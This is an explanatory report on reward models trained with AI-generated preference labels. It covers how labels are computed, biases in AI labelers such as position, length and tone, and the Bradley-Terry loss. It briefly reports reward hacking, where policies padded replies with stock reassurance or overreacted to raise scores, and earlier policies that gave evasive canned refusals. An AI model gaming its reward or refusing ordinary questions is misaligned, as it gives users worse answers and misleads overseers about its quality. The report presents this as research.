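# Training reward models on AI-generated preference labels, and checking what they learn

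## What reward models are and why AI systems label their training data

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use that number to train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that score well. They usually train the reward model itself on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a preference label that records which response is better. People supplied the labels in the first such systems, but since 2022 a growing share has come from AI labelers, which are language models instructed to compare the responses instead. Training a policy on rewards derived from human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judgments come from an AI system.

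Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it has no comparable test for whether an explanation is helpful. People can recognize a helpful explanation when they see one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Their running example is a real pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, to a prompt asking who the South African president is. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The human rater preferred the second answer, and the label records that choice without the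 reason for it.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

The pipeline took its lasting form in OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers began with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. A language model draws each next token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. For each post, which served as the prompt, the researchers collected several summaries, some from the current policy and some from other sources, including the poster's own. Hired labelers then saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.

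Developers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, whose output layer gives a probability for every possible next token. They replace that layer with a small one that gives a single number. The rest of the network keeps what it learned about language from its earlier training. They then train the network on the labeled pairs until the chosen response in a pair tends to get the higher number. A later section gives the formula used in this training, the Bradley-Terry loss.

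In the last step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities toward summaries that scored well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted far from its starting model, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Human judges preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate people, 43% of the time. For a policy with 6.7 billion parameters in the same study, differences in summary length explained about a third of its advantage over imitation alone.

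A trained reward model can also be useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This does not change the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third use, in which developers keep the highest-scoring responses as training examples for another model. In all three uses, errors in the scores affect what the user reads.

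### Loss, epochs and held-out pairs

The training loss measures how badly a reward model's outputs fit the labels on the pairs it is learning from, and training lowers it through many small adjustments to the model. An epoch is one complete pass through those pairs. Overfitting happens when the model memorizes peculiarities of individual pairs, including mistaken labels, so that the loss keeps falling while performance on new pairs stalls or gets worse. To detect overfitting, developers test the model on held-out pairs, which they never train on.

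A network with billions of parameters can memorize a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, so overfitting is a practical worry. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the most common practice is to train for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. But in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained their reward models for two or three epochs, until loss and accuracy on the training pairs levelled off.

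### How AI labels came to replace human ones

Collecting good human labels took a lot of work. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling firms, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Since even careful people differ on about a quarter of such pairs, any figure for agreement with humans should be compared with these rates.

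The first large set of AI preference labels came two years later from Anthropic and covered only harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles and had a language model decide which response in each pair better satisfied a principle drawn at random. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model. Lower cost was one reason for using AI labels. Another was that developers who changed what they wanted could edit the principles and rerun the labeler instead of collecting a new human dataset. The researchers also expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, at which point people could not supervise the work unaided. However, they warned that automating the judgments further could obscure how they were made.

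Lee and colleagues then trained one policy on human preferences (RLHF) and another on AI preferences (RLAIF), and asked people to compare each with a baseline trained on neither. On summaries, raters preferred the RLAIF policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the RLHF policy. The policies were small and the tasks were limited to summaries and chat, so the results are weak evidence about harder material such as long proofs. For the tasks tested, though, AI labels were adequate and much cheaper. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, at 2023 rates.

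The price gap has since widened. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the textbook, puts the 2026 cost of a human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared how much models improve when the same money is spent on each kind of data. It assumed a price of $1.30 per human-labeled pair. A synthetic pair cost one or two cents, including the generation of the conversation and both responses and 32 votes from the AI labeler. Most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. A thousand dollars bought 769 human-labeled pairs, which left the models about as helpful as before. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data result on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

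Those results compare whole datasets rather than labels alone, because the human and synthetic pairs also differed in their prompts and responses. An AI judge decided which outputs won, which might favor training data from AI systems, although in a small check the judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The policies also learned directly from the pairs through direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, so the win rates are less likely than the prices to apply to reward models.

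The low price of AI labels made very large datasets possible. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, used human-verified labels to guide AI labelers, and kept 26 million pairs. At $1.30 a pair, new human labels for those 26 million would cost about $34 million. Smaller datasets from 2026 also mix sources. *RightDiff* (2026) used a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters to annotate pairs from four public collections, and discarded annotations that contradicted the existing labels. The training set of *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 labeled pairs, 12,000 of which also include critiques derived from human critiques.

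Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he says that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, but consistent ones do not. If a labeler consistently favors longer answers, for example, the reward model will learn that bias more thoroughly from a larger dataset.

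### Judging without a separate reward model

If a language model can compare responses well enough to label them, it could also score the policy's responses directly during training. Lee and colleagues called this method direct RLAIF. They prompted a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each, and used the rescaled result as the reward. A reward model learns from responses that an early version of the policy wrote, and the policy's new responses look less and less like them as training changes it. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem. Human raters preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method, which trains a reward model on AI labels, when both used a labeler of the same size. However, direct RLAIF requires a full language model to judge every response the policy writes, so the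 researchers used their smallest labeler to save on computing.

Another option is a generative reward model, which writes an assessment in words before it gives a verdict or a score. *RightDiff* and *EnGRICH* both train models of this type. A person can inspect the written reasoning, but it takes longer to produce than a single number, and it has not always led to better judgments. Liu and colleagues found that their reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 70.8. That judge dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so the ranking may well have changed. The small model still takes less compute to run, which is why developers still train a separate network to copy a labeler's judgments. The rest of this report covers reward models of that kind that output a single number.

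### Three parties and three agreement figures

Judges could disagree about this invented pair of answers to a prompt asking how many days February will have in 2100. The short answer is correct: "28. Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." The long answer looks careful but is wrong. It runs to about 150 words, with a heading, a bulleted history of the calendar and a worked division. It states that every year divisible by four is a leap year, calculates that 2100 divided by 4 is 525, and concludes in bold that February will have 29 days.

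A person who knows the rule for century years picks the short answer. An AI labeler might pick the long one, and so might a hurried person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its textbook treatment of preference data that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the AI labeler does choose the long answer, and a reward model trained on its other choices scores that answer higher. The reward model has then correctly predicted the AI labeler's choice but not the choice of the person who knows the rule. Whether this pair counts as a success depends on which of three comparisons is used.

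| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Labeler-human agreement | Share of pairs on which the AI labeler and a human pick the same response |
| Model-labeler accuracy | Share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders as the AI labeler does |
| Model-human accuracy | Share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders as humans do |

Developers who train on AI labels can measure model-labeler accuracy with little extra work, because their held-out pairs already carry the labeler's choices. Measuring labeler-human agreement and model-human accuracy requires human judgments. For summaries, Lee and colleagues measured the first at 78.0% and the second at 74.2%, but on different sets of pairs, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

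Knowing two of the three agreement rates (labeler with human, reward model with labeler, and reward model with human) is not enough to calculate the third. Suppose the labeler agrees with the human on 78% of held-out pairs, and the reward model agrees with the labeler on 90%. If the reward model differs from the labeler only on pairs where the labeler agreed with the human, it agrees with the human on 68% of pairs. If it differs only where the labeler disagreed with the human, it agrees with the human on 88%. A reported accuracy of 90% on held-out AI labels is compatible with either result.

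Suppose the human and the AI labeler both choose the short answer about February, and the reward model scores it higher. All three figures improve, but they don't show why the reward model gave that score. It may have detected the error about century years. It may also have learned from its training pairs that brief answers tend to win, or that answers with headings and bold type tend to lose, in which case it would score a brief wrong answer just as highly. The PRISM pair raises the same doubt about length, because the correct answer there was also the longer one. What evidence would show that the reward model scores the short answer higher because it is correct?

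## How an AI system's judgment becomes a preference label

A reward model can learn to favor the short answer about February for its correctness only if its training labels tend to favor correct answers. Those labels come from a brief calculation on another language model's output, and small choices in the calculation change what a label records. Lee and colleagues described their calculation in full. They used Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023 as labelers, which are now several generations old, but the steps still show how labeling works.

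### One label, step by step

The labeler is a general-purpose instruction-following model with no special training in judging. Its prompt opens with a preamble that either simply asks which response is better or gives detailed rating instructions like those human annotators receive. A few worked examples with labels may come next. The source text and the two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, follow. The prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", so the next token is likely to be "1" or "2".

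The researchers read the log-probabilities that the labeler assigns to these two tokens, written here as ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and convert them to a preference with the softmax function:

P(response 1 is better) = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

Exponentiating a log-probability gives back the probability, so softmax here only rescales the probabilities of "1" and "2" to add up to 1. Suppose the labeler assigns a probability of 0.72 to "1", 0.08 to "2", and the other 0.20 to tokens that don't answer the question. The preference for response 1 is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

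For summaries, the researchers had the labeler reason before it chose. They replaced the ending of the prompt with a request to explain which summary was better, considering the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of each. The labeler wrote an explanation of up to 512 tokens. The researchers appended it to the prompt, restored the usual ending, and then read the two probabilities.

Finally, they repeated the procedure with the two responses swapped and averaged the results. Let A be the short, correct answer about February and B the long, wrong one. Suppose the labeler gives A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The average, 0.65, is the soft label. A hard label would record only that A won.

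The labeler chose whichever answer came first, so it picked A in one order and B in the other. A developer who stores only the hard label, "A", cannot distinguish this pair from one on which the labeler gave A 0.99 both times. The soft label of 0.65 shows some uncertainty, but not that the order changed the choice, because probabilities of 0.66 and 0.64 would also average to 0.65. The developer has to keep both probabilities to detect the change.

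Suppose that being shown first multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by a fixed factor. A's probability of 0.90 when shown first means odds of 9 to 1, and its probability of 0.40 when shown second means odds of 2 to 3. The factor must then be about 3.7, and without it the odds for A would be about 2.45 to 1, a probability of 0.71. The averaged label of 0.65 still favors A but understates the preference. Under this assumption, averaging always favors the response that the labeler would choose without the position effect, because each response gets the advantage once.

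### Position bias in the PaLM 2 labelers

A labeler has position bias if its choice depends on where a response appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured this by showing the labeler each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position both times. The largest model, PaLM 2 L, did so on 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S on 21%, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on 56%. In these cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first position 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 S and XS chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction that assumes the same direction of bias therefore won't work for all models.

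On these pairs, the label from a single query depends entirely on the order of the responses. If the developer picks the order at random, the label is random too. With PaLM 2 XS, this would affect more than half the dataset. A fixed order can do more damage. If a script always puts the newer policy's response second, PaLM 2 XS would favor the newer policy across the whole dataset, and the reward model would learn to prefer whatever distinguishes that policy's writing.

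### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI used almost the same calculation for its harmlessness labels. Bai and colleagues showed the labeler a conversation, one principle and two options marked (A) and (B), and used the rescaled probabilities of the two options as the label. One of the 16 principles asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Many of the others overlapped, but they found that varying the principle from pair to pair gave a more robust reward model than using one throughout. When the principle varies, a quirk in one principle's wording affects only some of the labels.

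Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in this setup. The researchers suspected that calibration was the reason. When a well-calibrated labeler gives an option a probability of 0.65, that option is right about 65% of the time. The labeler's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on the researchers' own test questions. Rounding them to 0 or 1 discards this information, so the reward model learns from a near tie as if it were an obvious case.

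Letting the labeler reason first caused a new problem. The written reasoning usually ended by naming an option, and once that text was in the prompt, the probability of the named option rose to nearly 1, so it was a poor measure of how close the decision had been. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair would have restored some of the uncertainty but required more computation. The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

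With that range, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.60 and one of 0.03 becomes 0.40. Nearly all the values had been extreme, so nearly all the labels became 0.60 or 0.40, and they still did not distinguish close pairs from easy ones. Training on these labels teaches the reward model to be mildly confident about everything, which limits how far apart it learns to score two responses. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

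Some policies trained too long against these reward models replied to harmful requests too harshly. Others added stock reassurance to most such replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were valued and worthy. This is reward hacking, since the phrases presumably raised the score without making the answers better. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive choices, and behavior seemed to improve. They describe the gains from the new wording, the mix of principles and the softer labels as qualitative, so the general lesson about overconfident labels matters more than the exact label ranges.

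That lesson still applies, because labelers now commonly reason before they answer, and many return only a written verdict without a probability. Developers can ask the same question repeatedly and count the votes, as Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues did with 32 votes per pair. If 21 of 32 votes go to A, its share is 0.66. This share measures how consistent the labeler is, which may differ from how often it is right.

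Another recent option is a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer in one pass and writes no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models on pairs with known preferences and found that calibration varied widely. One model, Solar Decide, was 90% confident on average but right on only 67% of a varied set of user questions. A soft label from that model would carry little more information than a hard one, so developers should check calibration on their own task before relying on the probabilities.

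### Random and systematic error

Labelers make mistakes whatever form the label takes, and it matters whether those mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose a labeler errs at random on 20% of pairs like the February one, each with a brief correct answer and a long wrong one. The correct answer then wins about 80% of the time. Its share will usually fall between 72% and 88% in a sample of 100 pairs, and between 79% and 81% in a sample of 10,000. Random mistakes weaken the preference that the reward model learns but do not reverse it, and more data makes the direction of that preference more certain.

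Now suppose the labeler is biased enough toward long answers to choose the wrong one on 60% of these pairs. In a sample of ten, the correct answers might still win more often by luck. In 10,000 pairs, the wrong answers will win between 59% and 61% of the time, and the reward model will learn to prefer them. More data reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias. Collecting more votes on each pair has the same limitation, because the labeler will keep favoring the longer answer.

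A different labeler may not help much either, and a majority vote among labelers does not correct the mistakes they share. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts and recorded which verdicts changed. When one 2026 language model changed its verdict on a prompt, another 2026 model also changed its verdict 30% of the time, compared with 10% when the first model had not.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between bias and judgment error. Bias occurs when something irrelevant to the task, such as tone or layout, changes the verdict while the quality of the responses stays fixed. Judgment error occurs when the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality, for example when it accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since a more knowledgeable labeler may correct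 errors of knowledge but still prefer bold type. Errors of knowledge can also be systematic. A labeler that believes every fourth year is a leap year will mislabel every question about whether 2100, 2200 or 2300 is one, and adding more such questions will teach the reward model the false rule.

Human labels can also have systematic errors. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting policy often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal. Bai and colleagues report that the policy they trained with AI labels for harmlessness was almost never evasive.

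### How newer labelers compare

The clearest comparison across model generations comes from the same study by Lukassen and colleagues, published in October 2026. They gave identical tests to two language models from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5). Each test changes one thing that should not affect the verdict. A judge may also give a different verdict when the same prompt is repeated, so the researchers sent every original prompt twice and subtracted those chance changes. The table gives the range across judges of the remaining changes per 100 verdicts.

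| Change to the prompt | Judges from 2024 | Judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The two responses swap places | 21–37 | 1–6 |
| A note claims that most people prefer the worse response | 3–15 | 1–6 |
| Redundant padding on the worse response | 2–16 | 0–3 |
| Redundant padding on the better response | 4–7 | 10–19 |
| An invented citation on the better response | 7–14 | 26–35 |
| An emotional tone in one response | 17–30 | 29–38 |

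These newer judges show almost no position bias after correction for chance. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 each changed about 15% of their verdicts when the two responses swapped places, not far below the 18% for PaLM 2 L. But they also changed about 9% when the same prompt was repeated, so most of their apparent position bias was inconsistency.

Other effects have grown. When the better response was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Some of the changed verdicts may be fair, because both responses reached the correct final answer and differed mainly in clarity, and a fearful tone may well make an explanation less clear. A judge could also have good reason to distrust the test citations, which were fabricated. Even so, a reward model trained on such labels would learn to mark down emotional language and citations,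 whether or not the developer wanted that.

Some AI judges still show position bias. All eight typed decision models changed between 8 and 24 verdicts per 100 when the order was swapped, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. *BayesJudge* (2026) found large differences among judges of machine-written summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs and whichever came first on only one.

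Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested LLM judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick the better of two summaries, swapping the order changed between 24% and 53% of verdicts. The position they favored depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned toward the summary next to the article. These judges, which include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, are older than the 2026 models in the table, and the summaries were close to paraphrases of one another. The researchers suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. That is plausible but unproven, since the pairs with changed verdicts were hardly more alike than the rest. If they are right, labels for reward models are vulnerable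 to the same bias, because two responses drawn from the same policy are often similar.

Letting the judge answer "equal" and asking it to reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. A developer could record these ties as 0.5 or drop them from the training data.

### Length and formatting

A preference for length is harder to establish, because longer responses sometimes contain more useful information. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Zarei and colleagues then had the models rewrite their summaries until each was about a tenth as long as its article. The longer summary then won 57% of the time, with an average gap of about one word. Many of the earlier verdicts had therefore depended on length or the content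 that came with it, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

The size of the effect varies with the task and the judge. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five responses to each question, and the longer response won 53.7% of the roughly 149,000 comparisons that these rankings imply. The 2026 judges in the table above penalized padding on a good response, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. A given AI labeler may therefore not favor length, and a correction built for one labeler may not suit another.

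Zhou and colleagues tested judges for twelve biases, including formatting. They began with pairs that people had labeled and used a language model to move a feature, such as attractive formatting, from the preferred response to the rejected one. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Moving the formatting overturned 41% of correct verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14% for o4-mini. The corresponding figures for length were 66%, 11% and 31%. Of the three, o4-mini was the least affected by formatting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the least affected by length.

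These percentages probably overstate the bias of the stronger judges. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so much of the change may be random instability. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a difference that is much harder to explain by chance.

### A labeler's own outputs and its examples

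Labelers may also prefer text that resembles their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found some self-preference in all of them. The effect was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o, and related Qwen models showed signs of favoring one another. A judge can also prefer its own family's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats adjusting for quality as central to measuring this bias.

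Other results suggest that judges don't favor their own model's writing. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120b judge summaries that included its own, and it did not favor its own summaries more than the other judges did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined results from earlier work on "AI-AI bias" and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing, only a general preference for text by language models. This general preference has little effect on the labels when both responses come from one policy. In a dataset that pairs human answers with AI answers, it could bias the labels toward the AI answers regardless of their quality.

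The examples in the labeler's prompt, which the developer controls, are another source of error. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed the four worked examples in the prompt. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of answers on one dataset, compared with 56.5% for human annotators, and 83% on another, compared with 63.5%. When three were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within two percentage points of the human rate.

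The experiment used one small judge, yes-or-no verdicts and one set of examples for each skew, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pairwise labels. A pairwise labeler may still favor "1" if "1" is the right choice in most of its examples, or favor longer responses if the longer one wins in most of them.

### What swapping the order cannot remove

Averaging over both orders cancels the bias toward "1", because each response is number 1 once. It doesn't remove a preference for long answers. In the odds calculation for the February pair, first place helped A in one query and B in the other, but a preference for length would multiply B's odds by the same factor in both, so it would remain in the average. Averaging also keeps the effects of formatting, tone, citations, resemblance to the labeler's own writing, and false beliefs about leap years, because these stay with a response in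 either position.

Such effects can change soft labels even when the winner stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues found that a claimed majority, a citation or an emotional tone often moved a typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. For the typical model, this happened on 19% to 24% of prompts in each test. A developer who compares only the hard labels before and after adding such a cue would miss the shift, even though it would affect a reward model trained on the probabilities.

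Removing position bias can lower accuracy. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time when they saw the responses in a single order, and 45.6% when their results were averaged over both orders. The judges preferred longer responses, but always picking the shorter one would have scored 79.9% on these pairs. Position bias had added noise that pulled agreement toward the 50% expected by chance, so removing it made the judges' preference for longer responses show more clearly.

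LLMBar's examples are deliberately misleading in this way, and ordinary data is less so. On the other seven benchmarks in the study, averaging over the two orders improved agreement with human labels, in one case from 69.0% to 81.5%, so the second query is worthwhile for labelers with position bias. A preference for length has to be found in other ways, such as comparing responses of equal length or checking the labels against human judgments.

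## The Bradley-Terry loss and what its scores mean

Most reward models learn from preference labels through a formula that comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from records of who beat whom. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that a beats b is a's share of their combined strength. A chess player of strength 3 should therefore beat a player of strength 1 in three games out of four.

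In a reward model, the competitors are responses to a prompt, and the score r is the natural logarithm of a response's strength:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives a simpler form:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid, also called the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for a difference of zero and approaches 1 for large positive differences and 0 for large negative ones.

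### Deriving the loss

Training looks for the scores that would make the observed labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the labels are independent of one another, their joint probability is the product of sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing which scores are best. Reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

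loss = average of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Lambert points out that maximizing the average probability, without the logarithm, would be a different goal. Suppose one model gives two labels probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.05. The second model has the higher average probability, 0.52, but its average loss is 1.50, against 0.69 for the first, because the logarithm heavily penalizes its confident mistake on the second label.

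Suppose a reward model scores the short, correct answer about February at 1.2 and the long, wrong one at 0.4, and the labeler chose the short one. The margin is 0.8, so the model gives the label a probability of sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69. The loss on this pair is −ln 0.69 = 0.371.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin, called the gradient, is sigmoid(margin) − 1, which here is −0.31. It is negative, so a larger margin would lower the loss, and training adjusts the network to raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one. The gradient's size, 0.31, is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong outcome. The table shows how it shrinks as the margin grows.

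| Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model orders differently from the label have the most influence on training. Some are pairs the model has yet to learn and others are pairs the labeler got wrong, but the loss treats both the same way.

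### Soft labels

A soft label, such as the 0.65 obtained earlier by averaging the labeler's probabilities over both orders, needs a small extension. If q is the label's probability that a is better, and m is r(a) − r(b), the loss weights the two possible outcomes by q and 1 − q:

loss = −q ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − q) ln sigmoid(−m)

The gradient is now sigmoid(m) − q, which is zero when the model's probability equals the label. The best margin is therefore the label's log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). For a label of 0.65, it is ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. The margin of 0.8 in the example is too large for this label, so training would reduce it slightly, whereas training on a hard label would have increased it.

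Even at the best margin, the loss on this pair is 0.647. A reward model that gave both responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693, only 0.046 higher. So when soft labels are near 0.5, a model that has learned everything in them can have a similar loss to one that has learned nothing. The gap is even smaller for Anthropic's clamped labels of 0.60, where the best margin is 0.41 and the lowest possible loss is 0.673.

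### Why only differences count

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so a reward model could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing its loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better.

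The Bradley-Terry loss does not train a reward model to make the offsets between its scores for different prompts meaningful, although they are unlikely to be arbitrary, since an ordinary reward model calculates all its scores with one network. This does not matter for best-of-N selection, which compares responses to a single prompt, but it does matter to a developer who wants to discard every response that scores below some fixed value. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry reward models for lacking a trusted threshold. Its alternative predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and can use extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to anchor the ratings.

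Comparing responses to different prompts would constrain the offsets. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tried this because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which should make them easier to label correctly. The resulting reward models selected better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, which meant assuming that its scores were comparable across prompts. It is less clear what a person or an AI labeler would judge when comparing responses to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

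### Margins without a limit

With a hard label, where q equals 1, no finite margin minimizes the loss. The gradient sigmoid(m) − 1 gets closer to zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. The same problem arises in sports rankings, where Fang and colleagues note that a competitor who beats every opponent gets an infinite estimated score. They cite a 1957 theorem by Ford, which shows that scores are finite exactly when, however one divides the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other.

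Reward model data usually fails this condition badly, because each response appears in only one pair and so has either won its only comparison or lost it. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, whereas reward model data typically has half as many comparisons as responses. If each response's score were fitted separately, the best fit would push the scores of all chosen responses to plus infinity and those of all rejected responses to minus infinity, and the fit would give no way to score new responses.

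A network avoids unbounded margins only to the extent that it scores different texts by the same features. Suppose it could detect only whether an answer is correct, and the correct answer won 80 of 100 pairs. The hard labels would conflict, and the margin that minimizes the loss would be ln(80 / 20) = 1.39. A network that can recognize individual pairs can treat the 20 exceptions separately and increase all 100 margins indefinitely. Developers can limit this growth by penalizing large scores or stopping training early. A later section covers how margins grow during training.

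Learning from such sparse comparisons also has theoretical support. Sun and colleagues proved that, as the number of comparisons grows, a neural network's scores approach the true scores up to a constant. Their proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with a numerical summary of the text, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that few comparisons have a nearly certain outcome.

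### What the lowest loss recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop the assumption that true scores exist and start from the labels themselves. For any two responses, let q be the probability that the labeling process prefers a to b, and let p be the probability that the reward model gives to that outcome. They proved that the expected loss, meaning the average over an unlimited supply of similar pairs, is a constant plus a measure of how far p is from q. When the two responses in each pair are different, it can be written as

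expected loss = average entropy of the labels + average divergence of p from q

The entropy of a label, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the label is and does not depend on the reward model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)), is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. No reward model can therefore have an average loss below the average entropy on new pairs, except by luck in a small sample.

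If every label has a probability of 0.8, the entropy floor is 0.50. The table shows the expected loss of four reward models on such pairs.

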